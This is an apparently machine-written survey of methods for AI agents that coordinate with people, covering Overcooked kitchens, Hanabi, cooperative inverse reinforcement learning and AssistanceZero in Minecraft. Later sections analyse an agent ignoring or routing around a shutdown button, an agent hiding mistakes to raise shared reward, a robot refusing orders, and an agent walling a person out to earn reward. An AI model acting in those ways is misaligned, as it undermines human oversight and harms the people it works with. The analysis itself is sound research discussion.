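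The Forced Coordination kitchen caused trouble for both Behavior Shaping and TALENTS. TALENTS attributes this to partners that cooperate badly. In that kitchen, neither cook can do the other's job, so a partner that dislikes its own job leaves the agent with almost no reward to learn from. TALENTS also chose such partners more often in later episodes, because it gave more practice to pairings that went badly. Adding more unusual preferences to a population can do harm if some of them make the task impossible.

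In a test with 119 people, each played four minutes with TALENTS, four with the simpler agent and four with a rival called GAMMA, which also generates its training partners with an autoencoder. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of the others. The researchers also claim that TALENTS got better ratings than both, but their detailed results support this only for fluency and trust, and only against the simpler agent. They dropped inactive players and people who failed attention checks. The reported statistics imply that about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of those ratings.

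### Instructions in words

A person could also tell the agent what she wants. This would spare her from learning a set of sliders, and the designer from listing every behaviour she might care about.

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, used an instruction to steer training toward one convention among many that score equally well. Before training, a language model reads the instruction and a description of the partner's last move. In their Hanabi version, it then answers a question about each possible action, such as "Should I play my card at position A?" Actions that get a yes receive a higher probability. The learning agent chooses the action with the highest value of

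Q(a) + λ log p(a)

where Q(a) is the return it expects from action a, p(a) is the probability based on the language model's answers, and λ sets how much the instruction counts.

Suppose a kitchen agent is told to "leave the deliveries to your partner", and the probabilities are 0.9 for fetching an onion and 0.1 for taking a plate. With λ = 0.25, which Hu and Sadigh used in a small test game, the instruction favors fetching the onion by 0.25 × ln 9, or about 0.55 points. The agent therefore fetches the onion if the two actions are worth about the same to the team, but takes the plate if doing so is worth one point more.

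The language model doesn't have to be good at the game, because the agent learns to play well through reinforcement learning. Hu and Sadigh trained one Hanabi agent to use colour hints to mark playable cards and another to use number hints. When playing with copies of themselves, both scored about 24 out of 25, as did an agent trained without instructions.

Ten people then each played with three agents: one without instructions, one with an instruction they had not seen, and one with an instruction they had read.

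| Agent | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
| Instruction not shown | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
| Instruction shown | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

Each row covers only ten games, but the gap between the last two rows is large. Both rows used the same kind of agent, so the benefit came from people knowing what the agent would do. This fits the kitchen experiment, where showing the settings made the partner more predictable. But the researchers wrote the instructions, so the test doesn't show that people are happier with an agent that follows their own instructions.

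The instruction also stayed the same throughout training, so a developer has to train the agent again to change it. Hu and Sadigh tried adding the language model's probabilities to an already trained agent instead, but this lowered the agent's score when it played with copies of itself and hardly helped it coordinate with the instructed agents.

Later work gives the agent language input that can change during play. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compresses messages into a short list of numbers for a small policy, so the agent can act quickly without running a language model at each step. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) trains an agent by imitation to behave in varied ways and steers it with descriptions. In one Overcooked kitchen, the description closest to the agent's play was always about quickly putting onions in the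 pot, with a similarity of about 0.91. But a high similarity score doesn't mean a person would agree that the agent did as she asked.

*Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) measured something closer to that. Its simulated rescue team changed its strategy after 70 to 72% of an operator's messages, usually within one or two decisions. A version that couldn't use language changed appropriately about half the time, so understanding the messages accounts for some 20 percentage points. If people react to missed updates as they did to kitchen agents that ignored their settings, missing more than a quarter of them will be a serious problem.

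### Preferences nobody planned for

With Behavior Shaping, the designer has to think of each behaviour, write code that detects it and give it a name people understand. Hidden-Utility Self-Play also needs a list of events, but their names don't matter because nobody sees them. TALENTS finds its clusters automatically, but the partners it learned from came from a list of nine preferences. It could learn from recordings of people instead, but someone would then have to collect the recordings.

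Automatic methods can find distinct behaviours without being given a list, but people may not recognise or want them. Any-Play trains its agent with behaviours chosen for being easy to tell apart, and people rated that agent low in Siu and colleagues' 2025 study of eight Hanabi agents.

What happens with a preference outside the trained range depends on how it differs:

- It may be stronger than the agent has practised with. Behavior Shaping draws a weight below −3 only about once in 740 times, so nobody should expect sensible behaviour at −5.
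- It may concern something that isn't on the list. If the cook wants the agent to stay out of her corner of the kitchen, no setting for deliveries or onions will say so.
- It may show up as a style of play the agent has never met. TALENTS will then treat her as the nearest kind of partner it knows. Its mathematical guarantee says that its predictions will be nearly as good as those of the best-fitting clusters, which isn't much comfort if none of them fits.

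An instruction can express a preference that no designer anticipated. But the language model has to interpret the instruction correctly, and the method needs situations and actions described in words. Hu and Sadigh point out that such descriptions are hard to write for a robot arm, whose actions are joint angles.

All the simulated partners in this line of work also have fixed tastes and don't adjust to the agent, whereas people do. *NestRL* (2026) trains for mutual adaptation in a kitchen where neither cook can finish a recipe alone. *ConventionPlay* (2026) points out that agents trained with fixed partners become followers, so if the person is also waiting to see what the agent does, neither leads. *ConventionPlay* adds partners that adapt, so the agent has to test whether its partner already has a plan before deciding to lead or follow.

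The test bed may also make all of these agents look better than they are. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original kitchens are inadequate for measuring coordination with new partners. Part of the difficulty in those kitchens comes from unfamiliar situations, whereas real coordination may also require partners to communicate or agree on a way of working while they work.

### When a person shouldn't have to set anything

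Some preferences affect the result and are easy to see from what a person does, so the agent doesn't need to ask about them. A cook who fetches tomatoes has already shown the agent what it needs to know, and filling in a form first would only slow her down. Observing also works better than asking in short encounters, and with beginners who don't yet know what the settings would do.

Her behaviour may not reveal a preference for delivering, though. She may carry onions because the agent keeps getting to the soup first, and an agent rewarded only for soup has no reason to find out whether she minds. A setting is more reliable for preferences like this, which barely affect the score or don't show in what she does.

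A sensible design would combine the two. The agent could start by guessing her preference from how she plays, show the guess as a setting such as "Delivering Dishes: Discourage", and let her change it, so she would have to act only when the guess was wrong. After she changes it, the agent should not override her choice with new guesses, since people seem to mind most when a partner ignores settings they chose.

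## Inferring a person's goal while working beside them

An assistance game bases the agent's reward on its partner's, whereas Hidden-Utility Self-Play rewards the agent only for soup. The agent isn't told what the partner's reward depends on, so it has to infer this from the partner's actions while they cook together.

### The assistance game

Fern and colleagues described a helper whose partner has a hidden goal in 2014. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the person as a second player who can also adapt. Their game has these parts:

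- a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and the odds of each next state given both actions
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, where θ stands for what the person wants
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action, the agent's action and θ
- a starting distribution over states and values of θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ

The game begins with a random draw of the first state and θ. Only the person sees θ. At every step both players see the state and act, and the same reward counts for both. A solution is a pair of policies that maximises

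J = E[Σ γᵗ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)]

The agent's policy can use only the states and actions so far. In the kitchen, θ could be the extra value of a dish that the person delivers herself, which was half a point in the earlier example. The agent now receives this extra value too, so it can get more reward by leaving the deliveries to her, provided it can tell that θ isn't 0.

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, also infers a reward from behaviour, but it usually assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show what this assumption misses. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the agent watches, and the agent then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

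Suppose θ is 0.52. Working as if alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. An agent that began with all values of θ equally likely can then infer only that θ is above 0.5, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the agent infers that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. With this agent, teaching in this way increases their shared reward whenever θ lies between about 0.45 and 0.55. The reward includes no bonus for teaching, but a better-informed agent earns more for both of them.

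### Fixing the human model

Finding the best pair of policies is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for a single actor who can't see part of the state. Here that actor is an imaginary coordinator who, at each step, picks the agent's action and a rule giving the person's action for every possible θ. With six actions and ten possible goals, there are 6¹⁰ such rules, or about 60 million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that exact methods therefore work only for very small games.

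A developer training an agent can't choose the person's policy. If a fixed human model supplies her actions, they become part of how the environment responds, as with the clone in Carroll and colleagues' kitchen. The agent is then the only decision-maker, and θ is the only hidden part of the state. *NOPA* (2023) models household help this way. The helper sees everything in the home except the other person's goal, and it tries to maximise the chance of reaching that goal minus a penalty for its own actions.

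The agent can summarise what it has learned about the person's goal, θ, in a belief, which gives each possible goal a probability. A fixed model of human behaviour doesn't adapt to what would help the agent learn, so if real people teach, the developer has to build teaching into the model.

### What one action reveals

Bayes' rule updates the belief after each action:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

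Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the cook wants to deliver soup or to fill pots. She fetches a plate. According to the human model, she would do that with probability 0.8 if she wanted to deliver and 0.3 if she wanted to fill pots. The probability that she wants to deliver is now

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73

If helping with the right goal scores 1 and helping with the wrong one scores −1, acting on the more likely goal has an expected score of 0.73 − 0.27, or about 0.45. Before she moved, the expected score was 0. If she fetches a plate a second time, and the two choices are independent given her goal, the probability rises to 0.88 and the expected score to 0.75. Waiting for that second action makes the help more likely to be right but delays it. If helping with the wrong goal scores −3 instead of −1, acting after the first plate has an expected score of about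 −0.09, and the agent should hold back.

An agent can also act on its belief without settling on one goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways of acting on a belief in a game with doors, keys and gems. One method takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals, weighted by their probabilities. The other picks a goal at random according to those probabilities and pursues it. The first method is safer when the quickest route to the most likely goal would put another likely goal out of reach, because it keeps both reachable.

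These calculations depend on the 0.8 and the 0.3, which come from the human model. If she would fetch a plate 80% of the time whatever her goal, because the plates are close by, then fetching one is not evidence of her goal, so the belief should have stayed at 0.5 and the help was worth 0.

### Houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person and an agent build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block, including air. Only the person sees the plan of the house. Either can move, place a block or break one, which gives over 20,000 possible actions, though few are valid at any moment.

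The reward is the fall in distance to the goal, where the distance is the number of blocks that still have to be placed or broken:

R = distance before the actions − distance after them

Each correct placement or removal earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1, although the formula printed in the paper has the sign reversed. Some help, such as digging out a foundation once the person has marked its outline, requires little knowledge of the plan, but helping with decorations requires much more.

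PPO, the algorithm behind most of the kitchen agents, could easily build a house when it knew the plan, but it learned to do almost nothing when the plan was hidden. A model trained to imitate human players finished 71% of the house on average when it built alone, with 200 placements and removals. When paired with the basic PPO agent, it finished 72% with 203, and the PPO agent contributed 0%.

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to noise in the reward. The reward is shared, so it depends on the human model's actions as well as the agent's. A sensible guess about the plan is sometimes wrong, and episodes last up to 1,500 steps. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks usually loses points, so the agent stops doing either before it has learned to predict the house.

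The researchers tried to make the signal clearer by rewarding the agent only for its own actions and adding a training term that encouraged correct placements. A version whose network had no memory built 7% of the house. But they warn that training with this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, since the agent may gain by keeping the person from acting. Suppose 100 correct placements remain. Under the shared reward, they are worth 100 points whoever makes them, apart from discounting. An agent rewarded only for its own placements gets 60 points if the person makes 40 and 100 if she makes none, so it could gain up to 40 points by walling her out of the house.

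### Predicting the plan, then searching

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the reward and the next state for each move. Here both depend on things the agent can't see, so the network has to predict them. It has a memory of the game so far and four outputs, or heads:

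- The policy head gives a probability for each of the agent's actions.
- The value head estimates the return from here on.
- The goal head gives, for every position in the grid, the probability of each type of block in the finished house.
- The human-action head predicts what the person will do next.

To choose an action, the program runs many imagined continuations of the game. In each one:

1. It picks the agent's action with the highest value of Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n). Q is the action's average result so far, p is the policy head's probability for it, n counts how often the search has tried it, and N counts all the tries from this point. The constant c controls how much the search explores.
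2. It draws the person's action from the human-action head and works out the next state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's predictions. If the goal head gives stone a 70% chance at some position, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40%, it is worth −0.2.
4. When it reaches a situation it hasn't tried before, it asks the value head for the rest of the return and updates the averages along the path.

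The program favours the actions that the search tried most often. Step 3 is the calculation from the kitchen, repeated for every block.

The games that result provide the training data. The loss has five terms, each with its own weight:

Loss = w₁ × (gap between policy head and search) + w₂ × (value head − actual return)² − w₃ × log p(true goal) + w₄ × (gap between new and earlier goal predictions) − w₅ × log p(person's actual action)

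Each gap is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The first term trains the policy head to choose what the search would choose. The third can be computed because the training program drew the plan and so has access to it. The fourth was added because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had most recently trained on. Removing this fourth term cut the agent's share of the house from 25% to 18%, although the margins of error overlap. Removing the network's memory cut the share to about zero.

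AssistanceZero's agent built 27% of the house when paired with the same clone that PPO had failed to help. Together they finished 80% of it, and the clone needed 158 actions instead of 200. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the policy head had learned to act well without it.

### Eight stand-ins for a builder

An agent that helps a clone may not help a person, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to build by reinforcement learning, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three were clones trained on 18 recorded games by five people. In half the games the people built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped them without seeing the plan. The remaining three used piKL, which searches for high-reward actions but starts from a clone's probabilities, so it strongly favours what a person might do.

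The table shows each model's cross-entropy in predicting the actions of people building alone (lower is better) and how much of the house the model finished by itself.

| Human model | Prediction error | Finished after 10 min | Finished after 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo games | 2.11 | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted games | 2.13 | 40% | 71% |
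| Clone, all games | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-trained models build too fast and predict people badly. The clones predict single actions best but fall behind over a whole game because their small errors compound. piKL is slightly less accurate than the clones on single actions but builds almost as fast as people do. Giving the clone's probabilities less weight made piKL build faster than people, and giving them more weight made it slower.

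The researchers then trained an agent with each model and tested it with all the others. The piKL models produced the best agents overall, and the two reward-trained models produced the worst. The researchers tested only one agent with people, the one trained with piKL on all games, so the evidence that piKL is the best training partner comes from tests with other simulated builders.

### Help for simulated builders and for people

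Laidlaw and colleagues compared this agent with two that learned by imitation. The first trained on 10,000 games generated by a clone. It learned to predict, without seeing the plan, what a builder would do, and it acted when it was confident. The second started from the first agent's network and learned to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. All three worked with the piKL model.

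| Agent | House finished | Builder's actions | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In the study with people, each of 16 participants built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varied order, alone, with the copying agent, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. Participants didn't know which helper they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the copying agent and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer block placements and removals with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided p < 0.05). Several participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had made the walls too tall and the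 person broke a block or two from the top, it broke the rest of the extra blocks.

The copying agent learned from only nine recorded games in which an expert helped, so its score of 1.7 is better evidence about imitation with scarce data than about imitation in general. The size of AssistanceZero's advantage is also uncertain because only 16 people took part, though the gap of 1.4 points is large compared with the margins of error of 0.3 and 0.4.

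The researchers also gave the participants their goal, in the form of a building plan. The reward counts blocks regardless of who places them, so someone who wanted to build the roof herself would have found the agent no more considerate than a kitchen agent trained to make soup. An assistance game can include such a preference in θ, but this one doesn't, and modelling people with that preference would require recordings of people who have it.

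### Inferring goals nobody has labelled

AssistanceZero's goal head learns from the true plan, which the training program knows because it chose it. Recordings of people at home come with no such label. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a language model that also reads images to infer goals from behaviour alone. At each step, the model writes down several hypotheses m about what the person wants and gives each a probability q. Its reward is

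Σ q × [log P(actions | m) + log P(m)] − Σ q log q

The first sum is larger when the model puts more probability on hypotheses that explain what the person did and were plausible to begin with. The second, the entropy bonus, is larger when the model spreads probability over several hypotheses. In the plate example, the reward is highest, at −0.60, when the model assigns 0.73 to her wanting to deliver and 0.27 to the other hypothesis, which is the Bayesian answer. The reward is −0.71 for an even split and −0.92 for full certainty that she wants to deliver. Without the entropy bonus, full certainty would get the highest reward.

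Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested the model in a simulated household, where a helper fetches and places objects for someone whose goal it has to guess. When the helper used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, programs simulating people finished their tasks 19.1% faster. The same model without this training gave a 2.3% speedup, and the much larger Gemini-3-Flash gave 17.7%. Allowing only one hypothesis reduced the speedup to 10.3%, and removing the entropy bonus reduced it to 5.2%. In a simpler grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup because their guesses kept changing, which made the helper repeatedly turn around.

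Twelve people then did four household tasks each. The trained model made them 19.7% faster, compared with 2.6% for the untrained model and 23.4% for Gemini-3-Flash. The gap between the trained model and Gemini-3-Flash wasn't significant (p = 0.24), but a test with 12 people could easily miss a real difference.

The method removes the need for labelled goals, but it still needs a model of human behaviour to estimate how likely the person's actions are under each hypothesis. A planning program did this in the grid world, and a language model did it in the household. If the model inaccurately predicts how people act, the training will reward the wrong explanations. Speed also doesn't measure whether people welcomed the help.

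### Does a shared reward remove the motive to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove incentives for deception, because the agent's success depends on the true reward rather than on anyone's feedback. In Lang and colleagues' software installer example, an agent could win the judge's approval by hiding a failure. If the agent received the judge's true reward instead, hiding the failure would lower that reward, because a hidden failure is harder to repair.

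The argument needs several things to be true:

- With the right θ, the reward covers everything she cares about, including whether the agent misleads her.
- Θ contains her actual goal, and the agent starts out giving it some probability.
- The human model is right about how likely she is to do each thing, given her goal.
- Training finds a policy that does well in the game, which PPO did not do in Minecraft.

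An agent that shares a person's reward has no motive to earn approval it doesn't deserve, but it still has a motive to mislead her whenever doing so increases that reward. Suppose a builder's reward depends only on the number of correct blocks, and the agent expects her to spend 20 steps checking a wall if she notices a mistake in it. Hiding a harmless mistake saves those steps and raises the shared reward.

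*Human Control* (2023) proves a narrower guarantee, that an agent in such a game shuts down when it should if four conditions all hold. The conditions are that the agent can work out the relevant hidden facts from its observations, that it can control its own shutdown, that it knows what the person has observed, and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

### When the model is wrong

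*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows the effect a single programming error can have in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the earlier name for assistance games. An agent can take a safe action worth 1 to the person, or a risky one worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. Both values of θ are equally likely. The person knows θ and recommends an action.

In one agent out of ten, somebody has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the agent calculates 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so this agent takes the risky action whatever she recommends and whatever it learns about θ. She loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. She gains at most 2 in any game, so the expected total is negative however she plays.

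A shutdown button doesn't help if the agent can choose to ignore it. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty agent expects 2 or 54 from carrying on. Although it is uncertain about θ, every value it considers leads to the same wrong choice.

Carey then hard-codes the agent to stop when told. The person can now order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys, which gives her an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if a route bypasses the point where the button works, the faulty agent takes it. Rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown doesn't solve this either. If the reward is large, even a correct agent switches itself off and does nothing for her. If the reward equals what the agent expected from carrying on, the outcome depends on whether the detour slightly lowers or raises the agent's total reward.

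Some theorems seem to show the opposite. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the reasoning behind them: an agent that is unsure of its reward will take a shutdown command as evidence that being off is better. The theorems assume that the agent's belief about θ is correct given what it has seen. If the sign is wrong, the belief is wrong, and more evidence doesn't correct it. The review adds that even an agent with a sound belief may ignore the command if it thinks the person is likely to be mistaken.

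A missing goal causes a similar problem. Suppose the cook mainly wants the agent to stay out of her corner, but the agent considers only "wants to deliver" and "wants to fill pots". She keeps making small detours, and the human model gives each one a probability of 0.3 if she wants to deliver and 0.2 if she wants to fill pots. After ten detours, the agent is 98% sure that she wants to deliver. Its probabilities must add up to 1 over the goals it considers, so high confidence doesn't mean that the right goal is among them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) describes an extreme case in which a robot refuses even a person's first order if no goal in its set would make that order the best one.

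One reply to this objection is to widen what the agent is unsure about. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) treats the person's biases as a second hidden parameter beside her reward, so the agent can interpret an odd action as a mistake instead of a strange goal. But the same action may then fit several combinations of goal and bias, and somebody still has to list the possible biases. Carey answers that no agent can reason over every possible world and reward, so some error will fall outside whatever list it has.

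Another reply is to test the human model and trust it less when it fails. Carey discusses a proposal in which the agent follows the person's suggestions for a trial period and then checks how well its model predicted them. This check would detect the cook's detours, since neither goal predicts them well. It covers only some kinds of error, but the game with doors and keys shows why it's still worth having. In the one problem where the helper's inferred goals were inaccurate, the method that minimised expected cost failed, while the one that picked goals at random sometimes helped.

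A defender of assistance games can also fairly point out that a reward model trained on comparisons depends on a model of how people choose between clips. The assumptions in an assistance game are at least explicit, so a developer can examine them. Data can also improve the human model, as it did in Minecraft with the move from PPO to piKL. Carey suggests aiming for agents whose obedience to a shutdown command depends on one small, verified piece of code instead of an entire prior and reward function. For an agent that works with people now, it is reasonable to use goal inference for help and keep the stop button independent of that inference. The claim about deception remains an argument about incentives, since the Minecraft study didn't measure deception.

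### Letting a person steer in one move

An agent can misjudge a person's goal by assuming that the person ignores it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a case with two blocks already stacked and two more to place, one by the person and then one by the robot. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

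She wants A, so she puts her block at the side. A robot that thinks she works as if alone reasons that this was the only good move for A and one of two equally good moves for B. If it gave A a probability b beforehand, the new probability is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, that is 0.33, so the robot still expects B and puts its block on top. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, and the result is still B. Whenever b is below a third, she cannot get shape A, however rational the robot assumes she is.

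The proposed robot assumes that the person knows it is watching. Someone who wanted B would do slightly better to put their block on top, because that move fits only B, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the goal is A. If people are perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain after a single move, and signalling doesn't lower the team's reward, because the team still places both blocks correctly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning solves the whole game when each goal has its own signals and no signal lowers the achievable reward, and that the calculation is then no harder than planning with a known goal. Their method doesn't yet cover games in which one action still fits several goals after this reasoning.

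To the worry that such a robot depends too much on people sending signals, they reply that it responds more to people's actions whether or not the assumption is accurate, so people have more control over the result. But more control doesn't always mean better guesses. Suppose 80% of people want B and nobody signals, so the people who want B put their block at the side half the time. The ordinary robot always builds B and is right for 80% of people. The new one is right for everyone who wants A but only half of those who want B, or 60% overall. If everybody signals, the new robot is right for everyone, and the ordinary one is still right for 80%. The advantage depends on people learning the convention, and the evidence so far is a calculated example with no human participants. The incentive to signal can also be so small that even a slightly careless person won't follow it.

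### What an agent can learn over many rounds

If the person and the agent can learn from each other over many rounds, they don't need a convention at the start. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game of T rounds. In each round the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both learn the reward. They measure success by assistance regret:

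regret = α × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (reward actually earned)

Their algorithms achieve α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, with regret that grows roughly as T^(3/4). In the long run, the pair therefore earns at least about 63% of what the best pair would have earned. The average shortfall from that level per round shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two players start with a shared code that links sequences of her actions to policies for the assistant, regret grows roughly as √T, and halving the shortfall takes only about four times as many rounds.

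The problem is hard because there are so many possible pairs. With ten preferences and six actions each, there are 6¹⁰ × 6⁶ of them, or nearly 3 trillion. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This limit applies to the worst case. Houses and kitchens have structure, which the goal head in AssistanceZero learned to use, and an agent may do much better on them than any algorithm can guarantee in general.

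The guarantees also hold only if the person follows a learning algorithm too and the assistant observes the reward after every round. A cook who silently minds losing the deliveries meets neither condition. The person's preferences may change from round to round, but their sequence must be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning is fundamentally limited when preferences can react to earlier rounds, as when the cook comes to like carrying onions because the agent always delivers.

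## Balancing help for the person against the task

In an assistance game, the person and the agent share one reward, so the agent never has to choose between helping her and doing the task. Most agents do face that choice, because their developers trained them to win a game or fill orders, and the person wants other things too. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*. A person and an agent stand on either side of an obstacle that only the agent can move, and the team has to get a coin. The agent can push the obstacle toward her, walk through and take the coin, which leaves her with nothing to do, or it can pull the obstacle out of her way so that she gets the coin. Both choices complete the task, but in a harder task an agent that always makes way for its partner may fail.

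### Adding the person's return to the task's

The simplest remedy is to train the agent on a weighted sum:

J = E[G + α × G_H]

G is the return from the task, G_H is the return that the person earns toward her own goals, and α sets how many task points one of her points is worth. Suppose G_H counts the dishes that the cook delivers. In the earlier example, the pair could serve eight dishes if she delivers them or 13 if the agent does. The first option is worth 8 + 8α and the second is worth 13, so the agent leaves the deliveries to her only if α is above 0.625. A developer can't work out the right value of α from the game alone.

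Gao and colleagues point out another fault. The person earns part of G_H without any help, and the weighted sum pays the agent for that part too. Suppose a player scores 5 unaided. With α = 1, an idle agent collects 5 points for her score, and so does one that trails after her all game. Gao and colleagues propose to credit the agent only with the difference it makes, which they call human gain:

human gain = her return after the agent's action − the return she would have earned anyway

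The idle agent now gets 0. An agent whose help raises her score to 7 gets 2.

### Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain

Gao and colleagues built a training method on this idea and tested it in *Honor of Kings*, a commercial game in which two teams of five try to destroy the crystal in each other's base. One person plays with four agents.

They first asked 30 experienced players what they want from a match. Each could vote for up to five goals from a list of eight, or add their own. A high MVP score (the game's rating of a player's own performance) got more votes than winning. The other most popular goals were taking part in team fights, "highlights" such as killing several enemies in a row, and collecting resources.

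The reward combines the four personal goals using fixed weights, such as 1 for a kill, −1 for a death and 2 for a highlight. These weights are the same for every player, so the agent learns to serve the typical player in the survey and cannot tell if its partner cares only about resources.

Training starts with Wukong, an agent that already plays to win at a very high level, and a human model that learned by supervised learning. It has two stages:

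1. Wukong plays alongside the human model without learning anything new. Meanwhile, a value network V₀ learns to predict from the current state how much the human model will go on to earn toward the four goals.
2. V₀ stops learning, and a copy of Wukong starts to. For each action in its games with the human model, the program calculates the gain, Δ = G_H − V₀(s). A second network, D, learns the average gain in each state from the positive gains only.

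The policy update in the second stage is

∇J = E[Σ ∇log π(a|o) × (A + α × (Δ − D(s)))]

The term ∇log π(a|o) is the change to the network that makes action a more likely given the agent's observation o. The bracketed expression sets the size and direction of that change. A is the usual advantage, which is how much better the task went than the agent's value network predicted. Δ − D(s) is how far the person's gain exceeded the average positive gain.

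The human model had four Wukong agents beside it, so V₀ is not quite what the person would achieve alone. If Wukong takes resources she wanted, an agent can earn a gain just by no longer taking them.

Training only on games with the human model made the agent worse at winning, so half of the training games had only agents. An extra input set whether the network should help or play to win. This input can also be switched during a match. Wukong's original value network estimates how well the match is going, on a normalised scale, and the agent helps the person when the estimate is above a threshold and plays to win when it is below. In simulation, raising the threshold led to more wins but worse personal results for the human model. Developers can therefore adjust the trade-off without retraining the agent. But a player whose team is losing gets no help with her own goals, which may be all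 she can still achieve in that match.

The weight α sets the trade-off during training. Raising it improved the human model's personal results but lowered the win rate. At very high values, the agent lost so often that the MVP score fell too. The researchers chose α = 2.

### What the players gained and lost

In the first tests, each agent played 10,000 games with the human model. Gao and colleagues compared their human-gain agent with Wukong and with an agent trained on the plain weighted sum. Both retrained agents helped the human model reach its personal goals. But the plain-sum agent followed its partner around for the whole game and won far less often, while the human-gain agent's win rate fell only slightly.

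The plain-sum agent lost so often that the researchers left it out of the tests with people. Those tests had 30 players, 15 in the top 1% and 15 in the top 30%. Each played 20 matches with either Wukong or the human-gain agent, without knowing which, and rated the agents from 1 to 5 after every match.

| Players | Agent | Matches won | MVP score | Highlights | Participation | Resources | Overall rating |
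|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | Wukong | 52% | 8.86 | 0.53 | 46% | 5.30 | 3.06 |
| Top 1% | Human gain | 46.7% | 10.28 | 0.87 | 58% | 6.28 | 4.19 |
| Top 30% | Wukong | 34% | 7.44 | 0.37 | 41% | 4.98 | 2.65 |
| Top 30% | Human gain | 30% | 9.10 | 0.75 | 59% | 5.80 | 3.95 |

All four personal results improved with the human-gain agent, for both weaker and stronger players. The weaker players even did better on these results with it than the stronger players did with Wukong. In one match, the agent let the player take a monster's resources, whereas Wukong had competed for them. A kitchen agent would do the same by leaving a finished soup for the cook who likes to deliver.

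The drop in wins is much less certain. At each level, 15 players played 20 matches each, for a total of 300 split between two agents. Gao and colleagues don't say how the matches were divided, but the percentages fit 150 per agent, which would mean wins fell from 78 to 70 for the stronger players and from 51 to 45 for the weaker ones. The paper reports no significance test for these drops. The combined drop is 4.7 percentage points. If every match counts as independent, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 12.5 points to a gain of about 3. Reliably detecting a 4.7-point drop would take about 1,700 matches with each agent. Wins also fell in the simulated games, so the drop is probably real, but there were too few matches with people to tell whether it is small.

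The ratings are stronger evidence. The gaps in overall preference are 1.1 and 1.3 points, and the margins of error are between 0.2 and 0.35. Players also earned an extra $2 for each win, so they had a reason to prefer the agent that won more. However, the margins were calculated as if 20 matches by the same person were 20 separate opinions. Players were also told in the instructions that their teammates would help them with their individual goals, which may have made Wukong more disappointing.

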